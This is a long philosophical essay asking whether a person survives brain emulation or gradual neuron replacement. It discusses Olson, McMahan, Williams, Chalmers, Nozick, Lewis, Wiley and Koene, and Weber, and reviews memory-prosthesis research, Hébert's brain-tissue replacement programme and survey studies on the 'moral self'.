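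An animal can't move into a computer. If a laboratory scans Ada's brain, the animal stays where it was, alive or dead, and the program that starts up later is something else. Memory makes no difference. Olson thinks each of us was once an embryo with no psychology, and that a patient who falls into a permanent vegetative state still exists.

Transplants are a problem for animalism. Suppose surgeons move Ada's cerebrum, the part of the brain that does the thinking, into another woman's empty skull. Most people believe Ada goes with it. Olson has to say that she stays behind, alive but without a mind, and that the other woman has received an organ from her.

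Jeff McMahan's account in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) avoids this result. He holds that we are embodied minds, and that a person continues as long as enough of the same brain survives and functions to support consciousness. So Ada goes with her cerebrum. She would also survive advanced dementia, even with nearly all her memories gone, provided her brain could still support some experience. McMahan also raises a real case that is awkward for animalists, in which conjoined twins with two heads and a largely shared body appear to be one organism but are plainly two people.

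A defender of McMahan can also answer the argument about the chair. A car honks only because it has a horn, and perhaps an animal thinks only because it has a part that thinks. In that case the chair doesn't hold two rival thinkers, and you could be the part that thinks. I find McMahan's view the stronger of the two bodily views, since it fits what most people believe about transplants and dementia. But a program that runs on silicon contains none of Ada's brain, so on McMahan's view, as on Olson's, it is a new individual, not Ada.

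### Further facts

Richard Swinburne, who believes that each person has an immaterial soul, imagines surgeons transplanting the two halves of his brain into two different bodies. Both patients wake up with some of his memories and character. He could know where every neuron and every memory had gone and still not know which patient, if either, was him. If a captor planned to torture one patient and make the other rich, Swinburne would badly want to find out which one was him. He concludes that there is a further fact about who he is, which the physical and psychological facts don't settle. Parfit would reply that once those facts are known, nothing remains to be found out, as in the middle of his Combined Spectrum.

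In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, Gäb (2023) reaches a similar position without relying on a soul. He wants to preserve his "minimal self", the quality that makes an experience his. He imagines a cable that makes your brain mirror his conscious states. You would see the flower on his table exactly as he does, but the experience would still be yours. He infers that neither a particular brain nor a particular pattern of information makes an experience his. Since nobody knows what does, nobody knows whether it would carry over to an emulation. He still thinks a dying person should probably upload, because she has nothing to lose.

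Gäb says that he simply knows his minimal self lasts from one day to the next. But an emulation of him would say the same about the day of the scan, just as confidently, and on Gäb's account it might be wrong. He can't treat the feeling of having continued as good evidence in his own case but not in the emulation's. If the minimal self is as mysterious as he says, he can't be sure that his own survives an ordinary night's sleep.

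The further-fact view doesn't strictly imply that an emulation is only a copy. For all anyone knows, Ada's soul might move to the emulation. Brown (2024), in *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, objects that this would require implausible assumptions about how souls pass from one object to another. But on the further-fact view, even a scan that recorded every synapse and trait wouldn't guarantee that Ada survives, because it could miss the one thing that made them hers.

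### Williams and the pain to come

Parfit took the prisoner and the surgeon from Bernard Williams's "The Self and the Future" (1970), the best-known attempt to show how strongly we identify with our bodies. The paper contains two stories, and its argument depends on the contrast between them.

In one thought experiment, a machine exchanges the memories and characters of two people, Ada and Ben. Beforehand, the experimenter announces that he will give one of the resulting people $100,000 and torture the other, and he asks Ada to choose selfishly which body gets which. It seems she should choose the money for Ben's body. Afterwards, the person in Ben's body will remember making that choice and be glad of it. Told this way, the story seems to show two people swapping bodies.

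In the other, a man tells Ada that he is going to torture her tomorrow. He then describes what he will do to her mind first, and Williams increases the changes one at a time:

1. She loses all her memories.
2. She also gets a new character.
3. She also gets invented memories of a past she never had.
4. The new character and memories match those of a real person, Ben.
5. The man copies them from Ben's brain and leaves Ben as he was.
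6. He also puts Ada's memories and character into Ben.

Like Parfit's prisoner, Ada seems to get no comfort from amnesia or false memories. If she should still be afraid at step 5, it is hard to see why she should stop being afraid at step 6, which adds only something that happens to Ben. But step 6 is the body swap from the other story. Williams admits that this perplexes him, though he ends by suggesting that Ada, if choosing selfishly, should send the pain to Ben's body.

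The stories support opposite conclusions, so they can't prove that we are our bodies. Ada's body also survives in both, so they don't directly concern a scan that destroys her. They are much more relevant to a scan that leaves her unharmed. If she should fear what will happen to her body even when the man will erase her memories first, she should certainly fear it when her memories will remain. So before such a scan, Ada should expect to get up from the table afterwards, whatever is happening in the computer.

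### What a copy is worth

If any of these views is right, better scanning won't help Ada survive, because it only makes the emulation more like her. Olson asks whether the emulation is the same animal, and McMahan asks whether it has the same working brain. The answer to both questions is no, whether the emulation has 95% of her synapses or all of them. Emulation A's missing synapses therefore don't count against it here, because it wouldn't be Ada even if it had them.

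Fidelity may still matter a great deal to Ada. If she wants somebody to finish her book and bring up her daughter, an emulation with her knowledge and affections would do this better than a stranger. Chalmers allows that the survival of an exact twin might console someone about to die, though he thinks it would be much worse than surviving oneself.

How much consolation Ada should take depends on which bodily view she holds. Olson accepts that psychological continuity may be what we care about in practice, even though it isn't what keeps us in existence. An animalist who agrees with him could regard her emulation as someone else and still be almost as pleased about its future as about her own. McMahan's view is less consoling, because he thinks a person's self-interested concern for her future must rest on the continuity of her brain. The emulation may carry on Ada's work, but on his account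 she has no self-interested reason to look forward to its experiences.

### BioDave and DigiDave

Chalmers builds an argument against all scan-and-copy uploading from the case of Dave and his upload, DigiDave. He calls the man who walks away from the scan BioDave. In outline, the argument is:

1. If the scan leaves the brain intact, DigiDave isn't Dave.
2. If DigiDave isn't Dave when the brain survives, he isn't Dave when the scan destroys it.
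3. So after a destructive scan, DigiDave isn't Dave.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Premise 1 is supported by the claim that BioDave is at least as good a candidate for being Dave as DigiDave is. If both are Dave, then they are the same person, because identity is transitive. But they don't seem to be the same person, since BioDave may be eating lunch while DigiDave is looking at a simulated beach. If only one of them is Dave, it is surely BioDave, who still has Dave's body. Imperfect emulation strengthens the premise, because a flawed DigiDave is the weaker candidate even when we judge by memory and character alone.

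Premise 2 is based on the idea that destroying a brain doesn't affect a computer. Suppose the laboratory scans Dave at noon and starts DigiDave at one o'clock. At half past twelve, in another building, a technician decides whether to destroy the brain. DigiDave will be the same in every detail either way. It would be strange if the technician's decision determined whether DigiDave was a man who had lived for forty years or someone who began to exist at one o'clock. Williams used the same reasoning in the 1950s about a man called Charles who wakes up with the memories of Guy Fawkes. Charles's brother Robert could wake up in the same condition, and they can't both be Fawkes. Williams concluded that Charles wouldn't be Fawkes even if Robert never woke up that way.

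Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider also conclude that a person would not survive uploading, but their argument does not depend on duplication. Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, counts them among those who think that people persist as physical objects do, by following a continuous path through space and time. A tennis ball crosses the net by passing through the places in between, whereas an uploaded person would vanish from a skull and appear in a machine, perhaps in another city, or in several machines at once. The data travel continuously along a cable, but data about a person are not the person. Corabi and Schneider doubt that an upload would continue the person even in some sense weaker than identity. They are equally pessimistic about gradual replacement, whereas Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, argues that it is rational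 to expect to survive gradual replacement but not scan-and-copy.

The argument that an emulation is only a copy works only if a person is something with a location. Wiley denies this, comparing a person to a type, such as a novel, and a body to one of its printed copies. A novel can exist in two libraries without having travelled between them.

The comparison with a novel is awkward because burning one of two copies does the novel no harm, but killing BioDave an hour after the scan would certainly harm somebody. Wiley answers that BioDave and the emulation have diverged by then and so belong to different types. But Ada today also differs from Ada yesterday, so an exact type can't be what lasts through her life. An exact type also excludes emulation A, which lacks some of her pattern. If we loosen the type enough to include both emulation A and Ada throughout her life, we have to say how loose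 it is, which again means asking how many psychological connections are enough.

### Ways to resist the argument

Chalmers thinks optimists can best reply by treating the nondestructive scan as a case of fission. Parfit imagines surgeons transplanting each half of a man's brain into a different body. If only one transplant had succeeded, the man would have survived, since people survive the loss of a hemisphere. It seems odd that he should fail to survive because both succeeded, yet he can't be both of the people who wake up. Parfit concludes that identity is not what the man should care about, because his relation to each of them contains everything that makes ordinary survival worth having. Dave could then admit that his emulation, DigiDave, wouldn't be him after a nondestructive scan, and still regard a destructive scan as about as good as living on.

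Parfit accepts a hard consequence of this in one version of his teletransporter story, where the scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth but damages his heart. He will die of a heart attack within days, while his replica on Mars is healthy. Parfit considers the traveller's situation about as good as ordinary survival. I doubt that many travellers would agree, because, as Williams's steps bring out, someone on Earth is still going to have the heart attack. Chalmers worries instead that if Dave survives equally as both the original and DigiDave, it is hard to explain why DigiDave should have a lesser claim to Dave's house.

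Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), rejects premise 2. A later person is Dave if he grows out of Dave in the right way, is close enough to him, and is closer than anyone else. While BioDave exists, he is Dave. If the technician destroys the brain, DigiDave is the closest continuer left, so he is Dave. Nozick illustrates the idea with the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove into exile. Three members who keep meeting in Istanbul might be the Circle if the others are dead, but not if nine of the others are meeting in America.

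The theory matches most people's first reactions, and Brown defends it as the best account of difficult cases. But it makes Dave's existence depend on events that don't physically affect him, which premise 2 was meant to exclude. Such dependence seems harmless for a club, because it matters little whether the Istanbul group may use the name. It is harder to accept that a person's life could depend on whether a stranger in another building is alive.

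Ties are another problem. If a technician starts the same file twice, neither emulation is closer to Dave than the other, so neither is Dave. Imperfection would usually break the tie, but in an absurd way. If one emulation lost a single synapse, the other would be Dave, even though nobody could notice the difference.

David Lewis, in "Survival and Identity" (1976), keeps identity as a condition of survival but counts two people before a split as well as after it. He treats a person as a series of momentary stages, spread out through time as a road is spread out through space. Two people can share stages before they split, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On this view, BioDave and DigiDave shared all of Dave's stages before the scan. We say that there was one man in the scanner because the two overlapped completely at the time. Premise 1 then fails, because it assumes that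 "Dave" named a single person.

Lewis's view avoids the contradiction, but it makes the number of people in a room today depend on what a laboratory does years later. It also implies, oddly, that when Dave thinks "let me survive", two people are thinking it, one of whom may have only a day to live. Lewis answers that their shared hope can only be that at least one of them survives. This is coherent, but a frightened man on a scanning table hopes that he himself will survive.

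Michael Cerullo and Keith Wiley reject premise 1 more directly by allowing one person to become two. On their theory of branching identity, BioDave and DigiDave both continue Dave, though they are not identical to each other. Cerullo sets the threshold at half of a person's psychological structure, partly because patients who lose a hemisphere survive.

Wiley argues that people who call the upload "just a copy" usually assume what they set out to prove. When they say "you will still be looking out of your old eyes", they already take "you" to mean the person in the original body. He also denies that survival needs an unbroken stream of consciousness. Neurons stop firing below about 21 °C, yet doctors have revived patients cooled to below 14 °C, and nobody regards those patients as replacements. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on the stream of consciousness, but it doesn't answer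 McMahan, because the revived patient still has the same brain.

Wiley treats personal identity as a relation that runs only backwards, so that BioDave and DigiDave don't have to be identical to each other. Each can truly say "I was Dave", and the question of which one Dave became is badly formed. But Dave has to answer that question before he signs the consent form. Wiley tells him to ask instead how future people will feel about him, but feelings are a poor guide. Emulation C might come to feel that it had been Ada if her family told it enough stories. Wiley also requires the right memories, but then identity depends on the memories rather than the feeling. That is close to Parfit's position, except that Wiley calls the relation identity.

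### A poor emulation now and a better one later

These replies were designed for perfect copies, or for two equally good successors. Real laboratories would improve their methods and could reuse old scans. Suppose a laboratory scans Ada's brain destructively and starts an emulation that keeps 60% of her psychological connections. Ten years later, it uses better software to build a second emulation from the same scan, and this one keeps 90%. I will call them Ada-60 and Ada-90, and assume that 60% is enough for survival on any view that sets a threshold.

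| View | Ada-60 while alone | Ada-60 once Ada-90 is running | Ada-90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| We are organisms or embodied minds | A copy | Still a copy | A copy |
| Fission reply | Has much of what matters | Has as much as before, but isn't strictly Ada | Has more of what matters, but isn't strictly Ada |
| Closest continuer of the Ada who was scanned | Ada | No longer Ada | Ada |
| Closest continuer of whoever was Ada last | Ada | Still Ada | A copy |
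| Lewis | A person who shared Ada's past | Unchanged | Another person who shared it |
| Branching identity | Continues Ada | Still continues Ada | Also continues Ada |

The closest-continuer theory needs two rows because its result depends on whom we compare the candidates with. If we compare them with the woman on the scanning table, Ada-90 is the closest continuer. Ada-60 may have spent ten years making friends as Ada, but she then stops being Ada, or turns out never to have been her, because someone pressed a switch elsewhere. She would therefore have a strong reason to delete the scan.

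If we compare the candidates with whoever was Ada the day before, Ada-60 is still Ada, because no one continues yesterday's Ada-60 better than today's Ada-60 does. But then an early emulation permanently prevents a much better one from being Ada, even though Ada-90 would have been Ada if the laboratory had waited ten years. I think this case damages the theory more than ties do, because a software update is enough to produce it, while a tie requires a coincidence.

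On Lewis's view, Ada-60 suffers no sudden loss, but each new release increases the number of people who shared Ada's life. If the laboratory eventually produces twenty versions that are good enough, then twenty people shared that life, and each of them got married at her wedding.

The fission reply and branching identity handle the case better, because nothing that matters about Ada-60 changes when Ada-90 starts. The fission reply also accounts for the difference in quality, since it implies that Ada had reason to care about both emulations and more reason to care about Ada-90. Cerullo's threshold doesn't distinguish between them, because both pass it, and it would exclude an emulation that kept 49%.

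Neither reply implies that Ada-90 is an upgrade of Ada-60. Ada-90 remembers nothing of the last ten years, and none of her mental states depend on anything Ada-60 did. They are more like sisters than like earlier and later stages of one life. If the laboratory deleted Ada-60 because it now had a better Ada, it would destroy ten years of experience that exist nowhere else.

Chalmers considers a longer sequence, in which a laboratory makes better and better uploads from a preserved brain and finally revives the brain itself. An optimist could regard the uploads and the revived person as branches of one person, while a pessimist would say that only the revived person is the original.

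People who arrange to preserve their brains can already leave instructions, and the right instructions depend on which view is true. If Ada accepts the version of the closest-continuer theory that favours whoever was Ada last, she should forbid the laboratory to start any emulation of her until the technology is good. If she accepts the fission reply, an early emulation does no harm to her prospects, though the emulation itself may have a hard life. If she agrees with McMahan, she should forbid anyone to slice her brain for a scan, because only that brain could ever wake up as her.

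## Whether gradual replacement makes a difference

Ada might refuse to have her brain sliced and scanned but still hope to end up in a machine through gradual replacement. Surgeons would exchange her neurons for artificial ones a few at a time while she went on talking, working and remembering. Her brain would never stop functioning, and no second Ada would wake up elsewhere. Many people who regard scan-and-copy as death think they could survive gradual replacement.

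### One per cent a month

Chalmers turns the intuition into an argument about Dave. Each month, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that plays exactly the same causal role. After 100 months, a little over eight years, his whole brain is silicon. Let $\text{Dave}_n$ be the person after $n$ months, so $\text{Dave}_0$ is Dave before the first operation.

1. For every $n$ below 100, $\text{Dave}_{n+1}$ is the same person as $\text{Dave}_n$.
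2. If that is true, $\text{Dave}_{100}$ is the same person as Dave.
3. So $\text{Dave}_{100}$ is Dave.

Premise 2 needs only the repeated application of the transitivity of identity. A critic therefore has to claim that one of the monthly operations ends Dave's life. Chalmers makes this claim harder to defend by shrinking each operation to the replacement of a single neuron. If replacing one neuron can kill a person, then the ordinary death of brain cells may already have killed some of us without our noticing.

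The argument resembles the sorites paradox. Removing one grain from a heap of sand seems to leave a heap, but repeating this eventually leaves a single grain. So a critic can say that Dave's identity is indeterminate in the middle months, or that Dave at each stage survives largely as the Dave of the next stage and less as later ones. On that view, the surgeons kill him slowly. Chalmers accepts that this reply is possible but sees no reason to think Dave is dying. The matter in our brains is gradually replaced over the years, so if replacement is a slow death, ordinary metabolism may be one too.

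The heap is also an imperfect comparison. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, point out that a sorites paradox needs endpoints that everyone agrees are different. A single grain is plainly not a heap, and the replica of Greta Garbo at the end of Parfit's spectrum is plainly not Parfit. But $\text{Dave}_{100}$ has Dave's memories and character, and the dispute is about whether he is Dave.

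Chalmers also argues from consciousness. He assumes, and defends separately, that Dave stays conscious when his neurons are replaced with exact functional duplicates. Replacing a few neurons doesn't interrupt Dave's consciousness, so it continues from moment to moment, and a single stream runs through the whole process. Chalmers argues that a person survives wherever there is a single stream. Olson would reject that last step, because he thinks a transplanted cerebrum takes Ada's stream of consciousness with it but leaves Ada behind.

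### From slow to instant

If Dave survives replacement over eight years, it is hard to see why he shouldn't survive it over several hours, then minutes, then seconds. Chalmers takes this series to its limit, instant replacement of the whole brain, and argues that if Dave survives the slow process, he survives the instant one. The argument starts from the most cautious method but ends up supporting something very close to scan-and-copy. This conclusion contradicts the argument from BioDave and DigiDave, so at least one of the two arguments is unsound.

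Chalmers thinks a pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages carry identity from one system to the next. People usually say that a ship is still the same ship if carpenters replace its planks over the years, while a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship. But he doubts how far the comparison goes, because the question about the ship may be only about words. He is "reasonably confident" that gradual uploading is survival and would choose it for himself.

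Wiley and Koene argue that nobody can consistently accept gradual replacement and reject scan-and-copy when both work perfectly. To make the comparison fair, they suppose that someone uses the scan to build a physical brain of artificial neurons, atom-for-atom identical to the one that gradual replacement would have produced. They then connect the two methods through instant replacement, in which tiny devices like those in Chalmers's version learn to imitate all of Ada's neurons, then all take over at once when someone flips a master switch.

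Scan-and-copy differs from gradual replacement mainly in distance, since the new brain is across the room instead of inside Ada's skull. But gradual replacement also moves each neuron's function some distance, because a device can't occupy the same place as the neuron it replaces. Wiley and Koene put the gap between their centres at roughly 10 to 100 micrometres. Anyone who thinks distance matters has to say either that survival stops at some exact distance or that Ada's identity blends into someone else's as the distance grows. Wiley and Koene find both options absurd, because the finished brains would be exactly alike.

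They also add up all the small jumps to get hundreds or even thousands of kilometres, which makes a few metres across a room seem trivial by comparison. This is a poor argument. If a million people each step one metre to the left, the crowd has moved one metre, not a thousand kilometres. The rest of their case doesn't depend on this argument.

Instant and gradual replacement differ only in speed, and even gradual replacement would be fast. Surgeons would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second, day and night, to finish in 100 days, and a million a second to finish in one day. Anyone who thinks speed matters faces the same choice between an exact speed at which identity is lost and a partial loss that grows with speed, and no measurement of the finished brain could detect either. Wiley and Koene prefer the simpler theory that speed is irrelevant. They conclude that either both methods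 preserve identity or neither does, and they think both do.

Much of this rests on the finished brains being identical, but identical things can have different histories, and whether something has continued to exist depends on its history. A person with no causal connection to Ada would not be Ada, even if she resembled Ada exactly. Weber makes this point against Wiley and Koene, then tries to identify which kind of history matters.

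### Old parts and new parts

Weber starts with ordinary objects. If a garage replaces a car's worn parts over many years, the owner still has the same car, but if it throws out every part in one day and assembles the same model from new ones, the owner has a new car. So the speed of replacement seems to matter, and Weber wants to explain why.

His explanation is immanent causation, which is causation within a single object rather than between objects. A rock exists and is round today largely because it existed and was round yesterday. On this account, something lasts only if its earlier states cause its later ones from within. If a Michelangelo statue crumbled, collecting the original dust and arranging it exactly as before would therefore produce only a replica.

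He illustrates the effect of speed with an object of 100 parts. A new part counts as old once it has worked alongside the others for three units of time. The level of immanent causation is the share of old parts among those producing the object's next state. If one part is replaced per unit of time, three parts are new at any moment once the process is under way, so the level is 97%. At five parts per unit it is 85%, and at ten it is 70%. Replacing $r$ parts per unit gives a level of $1 - 3r/100$, until it reaches zero. Replacing all the parts at once reduces the level to zero immediately.

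Chalmers's schedule replaces one part of Dave's brain each month. Dave would then have one piece of mental hardware throughout, which slowly turned from a biological brain into a silicon one. Instant replacement and scan-and-copy would each involve two pieces of hardware, the first of which is destroyed. Anyone who thinks a person lasts as long as her mental hardware does can therefore hold that Dave survives gradual replacement but not the other two procedures. Weber adds that animalists may agree, because gradual replacement can leave the rest of the animal alive.

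He admits that the view requires either an exact cutoff or some borderline cases of survival, but so does our ordinary view of cars and trees. He suggests that survival may be complete above some threshold, so a level of 85% need not mean that Ada 85% survives. He thinks borderline survival seems impossible to us because we imagine such cases from the inside, and nobody can imagine a borderline experience.

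This shows that a person can consistently prefer gradual replacement. The weakest part of Weber's account is its explanation of how a new part becomes old, which he says happens when the part contributes actively to the brain's work. Suppose each device shares its neuron's work for a year, handling every other signal, before the master switch kills all the neurons at once. By Weber's test, the devices already seem to be old parts by then, so Ada would survive losing every neuron in an instant. Weber could accept that, but then how fast she loses her neurons would matter much less than how long the devices have worked with them.

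Corabi and Schneider object that scan-and-copy would require a person to jump through space, and they think gradual replacement has the same problems. Wiley and Koene's micrometre gaps support this objection, since they turn gradual replacement into billions of small jumps. But a ship stays where it is when a carpenter replaces one of its planks. The objection is serious if a person is a pattern of activity that passes from neuron to device, and much less so if, as Weber thinks, a person stays with her hardware.

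### When the new parts are imperfect

All these arguments assume that the replacement parts are perfect. Wiley and Koene set flawed procedures aside as off topic, though they remark that partial survival makes sense only for flawed procedures.

Suppose each new part reproduces 99% of what the old part did, on whatever measure we choose, and an error in one part doesn't affect the others. After $n$ months, surgeons have replaced $n$ of the 100 parts, and the average error across the whole brain is $n/100$%. The error reaches 0.5% after 50 months and 1% after 100, so the finished brain has a fidelity of 99%. The errors don't compound, because each part is replaced only once. They would compound if the whole brain were copied 100 times, each time from the previous copy, and the fidelity would then fall to $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

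An average accuracy of 99% could mean that every part is slightly off, or that 99 parts in 100 are perfect and the other is useless. If the useless part is the one Ada needs to recognise faces, she will lose that ability despite the high average.

In a living brain, errors probably would affect one another. A device learns its job by observing a neuron, and by the sixtieth month that neuron has spent years adjusting to artificial neighbours. A perfect device would then copy a neuron that had already changed. To see how this can add up, suppose that surgeons work along a chain of parts, and that each part takes on a share $c$ of the error in the part replaced before it. If each device also adds 1% of its own, the error in part $n$ is

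$$e_n = 1\% + c\,e_{n-1}, \qquad e_0 = 0,$$

up to a maximum of 100%.

| Share of error passed on ($c$) | Error in the last part | Fidelity of the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% |
| 50% | 2% | 98% |
| 90% | 10% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% | 49.5% |
| 110% | 100% | 17% |

When neighbours damp most of an error, the error levels off. When they pass all of it on, it grows steadily. When they amplify it, every part from the 26th onwards is completely wrong. Nobody knows the value of $c$ for a human brain, or whether a single number could describe it. The table's figures also depend on all the errors pushing the same way, as they would if every device fired slightly too easily. Errors in random directions would mostly cancel. With $c$ at 100%, the last part would then typically be off by about 10%, because random errors grow with the square root of the number of steps.

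Surgeons could try to prevent drift by fitting every device to a recording made before the first operation. But Ada will learn things and change her mind over the eight years of operations, and a device fitted to the old recording would undo some of that. It might also work badly with neighbouring parts of her brain that had changed since the recording. Without a second Ada who never had the operations, it would be hard to tell which of her changes were errors and which came from getting older.

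### How a brain can compensate for a fault or hide it

If a replacement device fires too weakly, the neurons that receive its signals may become more sensitive to them, returning the circuit's output to normal. This compensation is an advantage of replacing parts in a working brain. A scan-and-copy emulation with the same fault would start with all its errors at once.

Compensation also makes faults harder to find. Ada feels fine and passes her tests, so the surgeons continue. They then replace the oversensitive neurons, and the new devices copy the oversensitivity. If an engineer later repairs the weak device, the circuit will overreact, because the neighbouring devices still compensate for the fault.

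The remaining neurons may also become too few to compensate for the devices' faults, a problem that wouldn't arise with perfect devices. Suppose that none of the devices can learn, which is the fault in emulation B. When 10% of Ada's brain is artificial, the other 90% can do the learning, and she may notice nothing. When 90% is artificial, very little of her brain can still adapt, and after the last operation none of it can. Each operation replaces the same amount of her brain, but the later ones do more harm. So seventy successful months would be weak evidence that the last thirty will go well.

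Ada could at least stop the process if she noticed something wrong, which no one can do halfway through a destructive scan. She might not notice, though. If the devices slowly changed her values, she would judge each change by the values she had by then.

This does not refute the argument that Dave survives. Even if his fidelity ends at 49.5%, no single month changes much, so a defender of the argument can still say that each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's. Weber's condition may also hold throughout, since it concerns which parts do the causing, not how well they match the originals. So Dave might survive gradual replacement but lose half of what he knew and wanted. He would have psychological continuity with much less connectedness, as with repeated copying. If he cares mainly about his memories and plans, a single scan with 95% fidelity could serve him better.

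### Memory prostheses

The nearest thing to an artificial brain part is a device for the hippocampus, which forms new memories. In the hippocampus, an area called CA3 sends signals to another called CA1. Theodore Berger and colleagues built a chip that records neurons firing in CA3, uses a mathematical model to predict how neurons in CA1 should fire, and stimulates them to match. *Memory Prosthesis*, a review, describes a test in rats after the researchers had chemically damaged the connection between the two areas. The rats had to remember a sample through a delay and then choose the alternative. They succeeded more than 90% of the time with the chip and less than 50% without it.

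This supports one assumption behind gradual replacement, that a living circuit can work with an artificial link. It doesn't show that the chip reproduced the lost tissue in detail. The model predicts output spikes from input spikes, and it could predict the output well without a counterpart for each synapse it bypasses.

Hampson, Song, Berger and colleagues (2018) tested hippocampal stimulation in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes there for medical reasons. Patients saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. The team fitted a model to each patient's own CA3 and CA1 firing, then used it to stimulate CA1 while the patient looked at the picture. Short-term performance improved by 37%, and later recognition of the pictures by 35%. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) extended the work to particular features and categories of what patients see.

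*Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* studied people with head injuries who still had their hippocampi, so the stimulation assisted the tissue without replacing it. By the paper's own standard, a true prosthesis would have to replace the output of the hippocampus as well as bypass the damage. Every theory of identity agrees that these patients remained the same people, because nearly all of each brain was untouched, so the case doesn't help decide between the theories. The device also acts on the formation of new memories, so its success is little evidence about whether old ones would survive a replacement.

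A replacement part can also improve memory without being faithful to the original. If Ada has always been forgetful, a part that improves her recall by 37% departs from how her memory worked before. *Delaying memory decline* describes a 2013 experiment in which researchers took firing patterns from trained rats and used them to stimulate the hippocampi of untrained rats, whose working memory improved. Because the patterns came from other animals, the improvement doesn't show that a device has preserved its user's own way of remembering.

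### Slow tumours and new tissue

The biologist Jean Hébert wants to gradually replace the ageing neocortex, the brain's outer layer, with young tissue. Part of his evidence comes from rare patients with slow-growing benign tumours. MIT Technology Review's *This researcher wants to replace your brain, little by little* describes a man whose tumour grew to the size of an orange. His speech and behaviour never seemed to change, even when surgeons removed the tumour. Hébert concludes that the man's brain had time to move its memories elsewhere, and that surgeons could replace the neocortex slowly without losing the information in it.

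A stroke in the same place might well have left the man disabled, so the case suggests that speed matters in practice. It is much weaker evidence that memories moved, because other regions may have held them all along, or he may have lost some that nobody tested. The tumour also didn't perform the functions of the tissue it displaced, so the case shows that a brain can manage with less tissue, but not that it can work with substitutes. The case doesn't favour any theory of identity over another, because the man kept the rest of his own brain.

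Chalmers's circuits do the old part's job from the moment surgeons install them, but Hébert's tissue would resemble that of a fetus and would have learned nothing yet. He described it as "ready to absorb and learn your information". Everything personal would have to pass into it from the surrounding brain. If surgeons went faster than the tissue could learn, Ada might lose her memories even though her brain still worked. Wiley and Koene could treat speed as irrelevant only because they assumed that every procedure gave the same result.

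It is uncertain whether the tissue would learn at all. In his early experiments, Hébert removed small pieces of mouse brain and injected embryonic cells. Rusty Gage, a pioneer of neural transplants at the Salk Institute, told MIT Technology Review that fetal tissue can mature in an adult brain, but that nobody has convincingly shown larger pieces taking over the function of the tissue they replace.

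Grafts do better in an empty, newborn brain. The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids flourish in emptied mouse cortex* (2026) reports that human cortical tissue formed active circuits in newborn mice bred to lack nearly all of their own cortex. EconoTimes' *Human Grafts Made Up 91.9% of Engineered Mice's Cortical Tissue* (2026) reports that each mouse received four pieces of tissue, and that after three months human tissue made up 91.9% of the cortical volume in seven mice. The mice ran mazes, but the results don't establish what the human neurons contributed. These mice also had no earlier cortex full of memories for the grafts to take over.

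The US health research agency ARPA-H hired Hébert in 2024, after he proposed a $110 million project to test his ideas in monkeys and other animals. He now runs FRONT, its programme on repairing the neocortex. ARPA-H's *FRONT program selects performer team* names Sophrosyne Biosciences as leader of the team, which has five years, in three phases, to develop grafts from adult-derived stem cells. The initial target is stroke damage confined to the motor cortex, according to ARPA-H's *Beyond Supportive Therapy*. The programme will measure whether the grafts connect with the healthy tissue around them, form normal layers and restore function.

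Success would greatly help patients, but the stroke has already destroyed whatever the missing tissue stored, so a patient who moves her hand again may have learned to from scratch. To test Hébert's larger idea, researchers would have to train an animal, replace piece by piece the healthy tissue that the memory depends on, and see whether the animal still remembered without retraining.

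## Whether memories or values matter more to identity

An imperfect emulation could preserve Ada's memories but not her values, or the reverse. Emulation D remembers her life but has altered values. Emulation C has population averages in place of her synaptic strengths. If we assume for simplicity that C's wiring preserves her character, C is as kind and stubborn as she was but remembers almost nothing that happened to her. A long tradition descending from Locke ties identity to memory, which would make D closer to Ada. When psychologists ask the public, the answers mostly favour C.

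### Jim's brain transplant

*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online experiments with American participants. In one, 148 people read about Jim, who injures his head in a car crash. Surgeons replace the damaged parts of his brain with stock tissue. Depending on the version, Jim wakes up unchanged, unable to recognise objects, without desires, without his memories, or without a moral conscience. Otherwise he thinks and acts as before.

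Participants then rated how much they agreed that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 for the unchanged Jim, 2.7 for the one who couldn't recognise objects, and 3.7 for both the Jim without memories and the Jim without desires. It was 4.8 for the Jim without a conscience, the only average above the neutral midpoint of 4.

Two of the other experiments covered many more changes. In one, participants imagined pills that each remove a single trait, and rated how different the person would be. In the other, they imagined meeting a friend after forty years and rated how much each change altered the friend's "true self".

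| What changes | Pill (209 people) | Old friend (79 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral traits | 60.7% | 62.3% |
| Personality | 51.8% | 45.3% |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Memories | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Basic cognition, such as attention | not tested | 38.1% |
| Perception | 37.7% | 29.7% |

Scores for individual memories varied widely. Losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53.4%, while losing memories of commuting scored 21.7%, less than losing one's nearsightedness (32.0%). Participants seem to have cared most about what connects a person to other people. Becoming unable to recognise loved ones scored 69.0%, but becoming unable to recognise celebrities scored only 18.9%.

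The term "values" is just as broad. Losing empathy scored 64.3%, but no longer wanting to be a doctor scored 35.5%. By these ratings, D is closer to Ada than C, who has lost her childhood memories, if D has only lost interest in being a doctor, but C is closer if D has stopped caring when others suffer. D's decision to sell the house that Ada meant to leave to her sister could be either kind of change, since D may have a new financial plan or may have lost her affection for her sister.

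Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, report that they replicated the basic result and extended the study to compare morality with ideology and religion. But according to *Investigating the Moral Self*, a research summary, people who score higher on a measure of psychopathy give moral traits less extra weight, or none.

### Families of people with dementia

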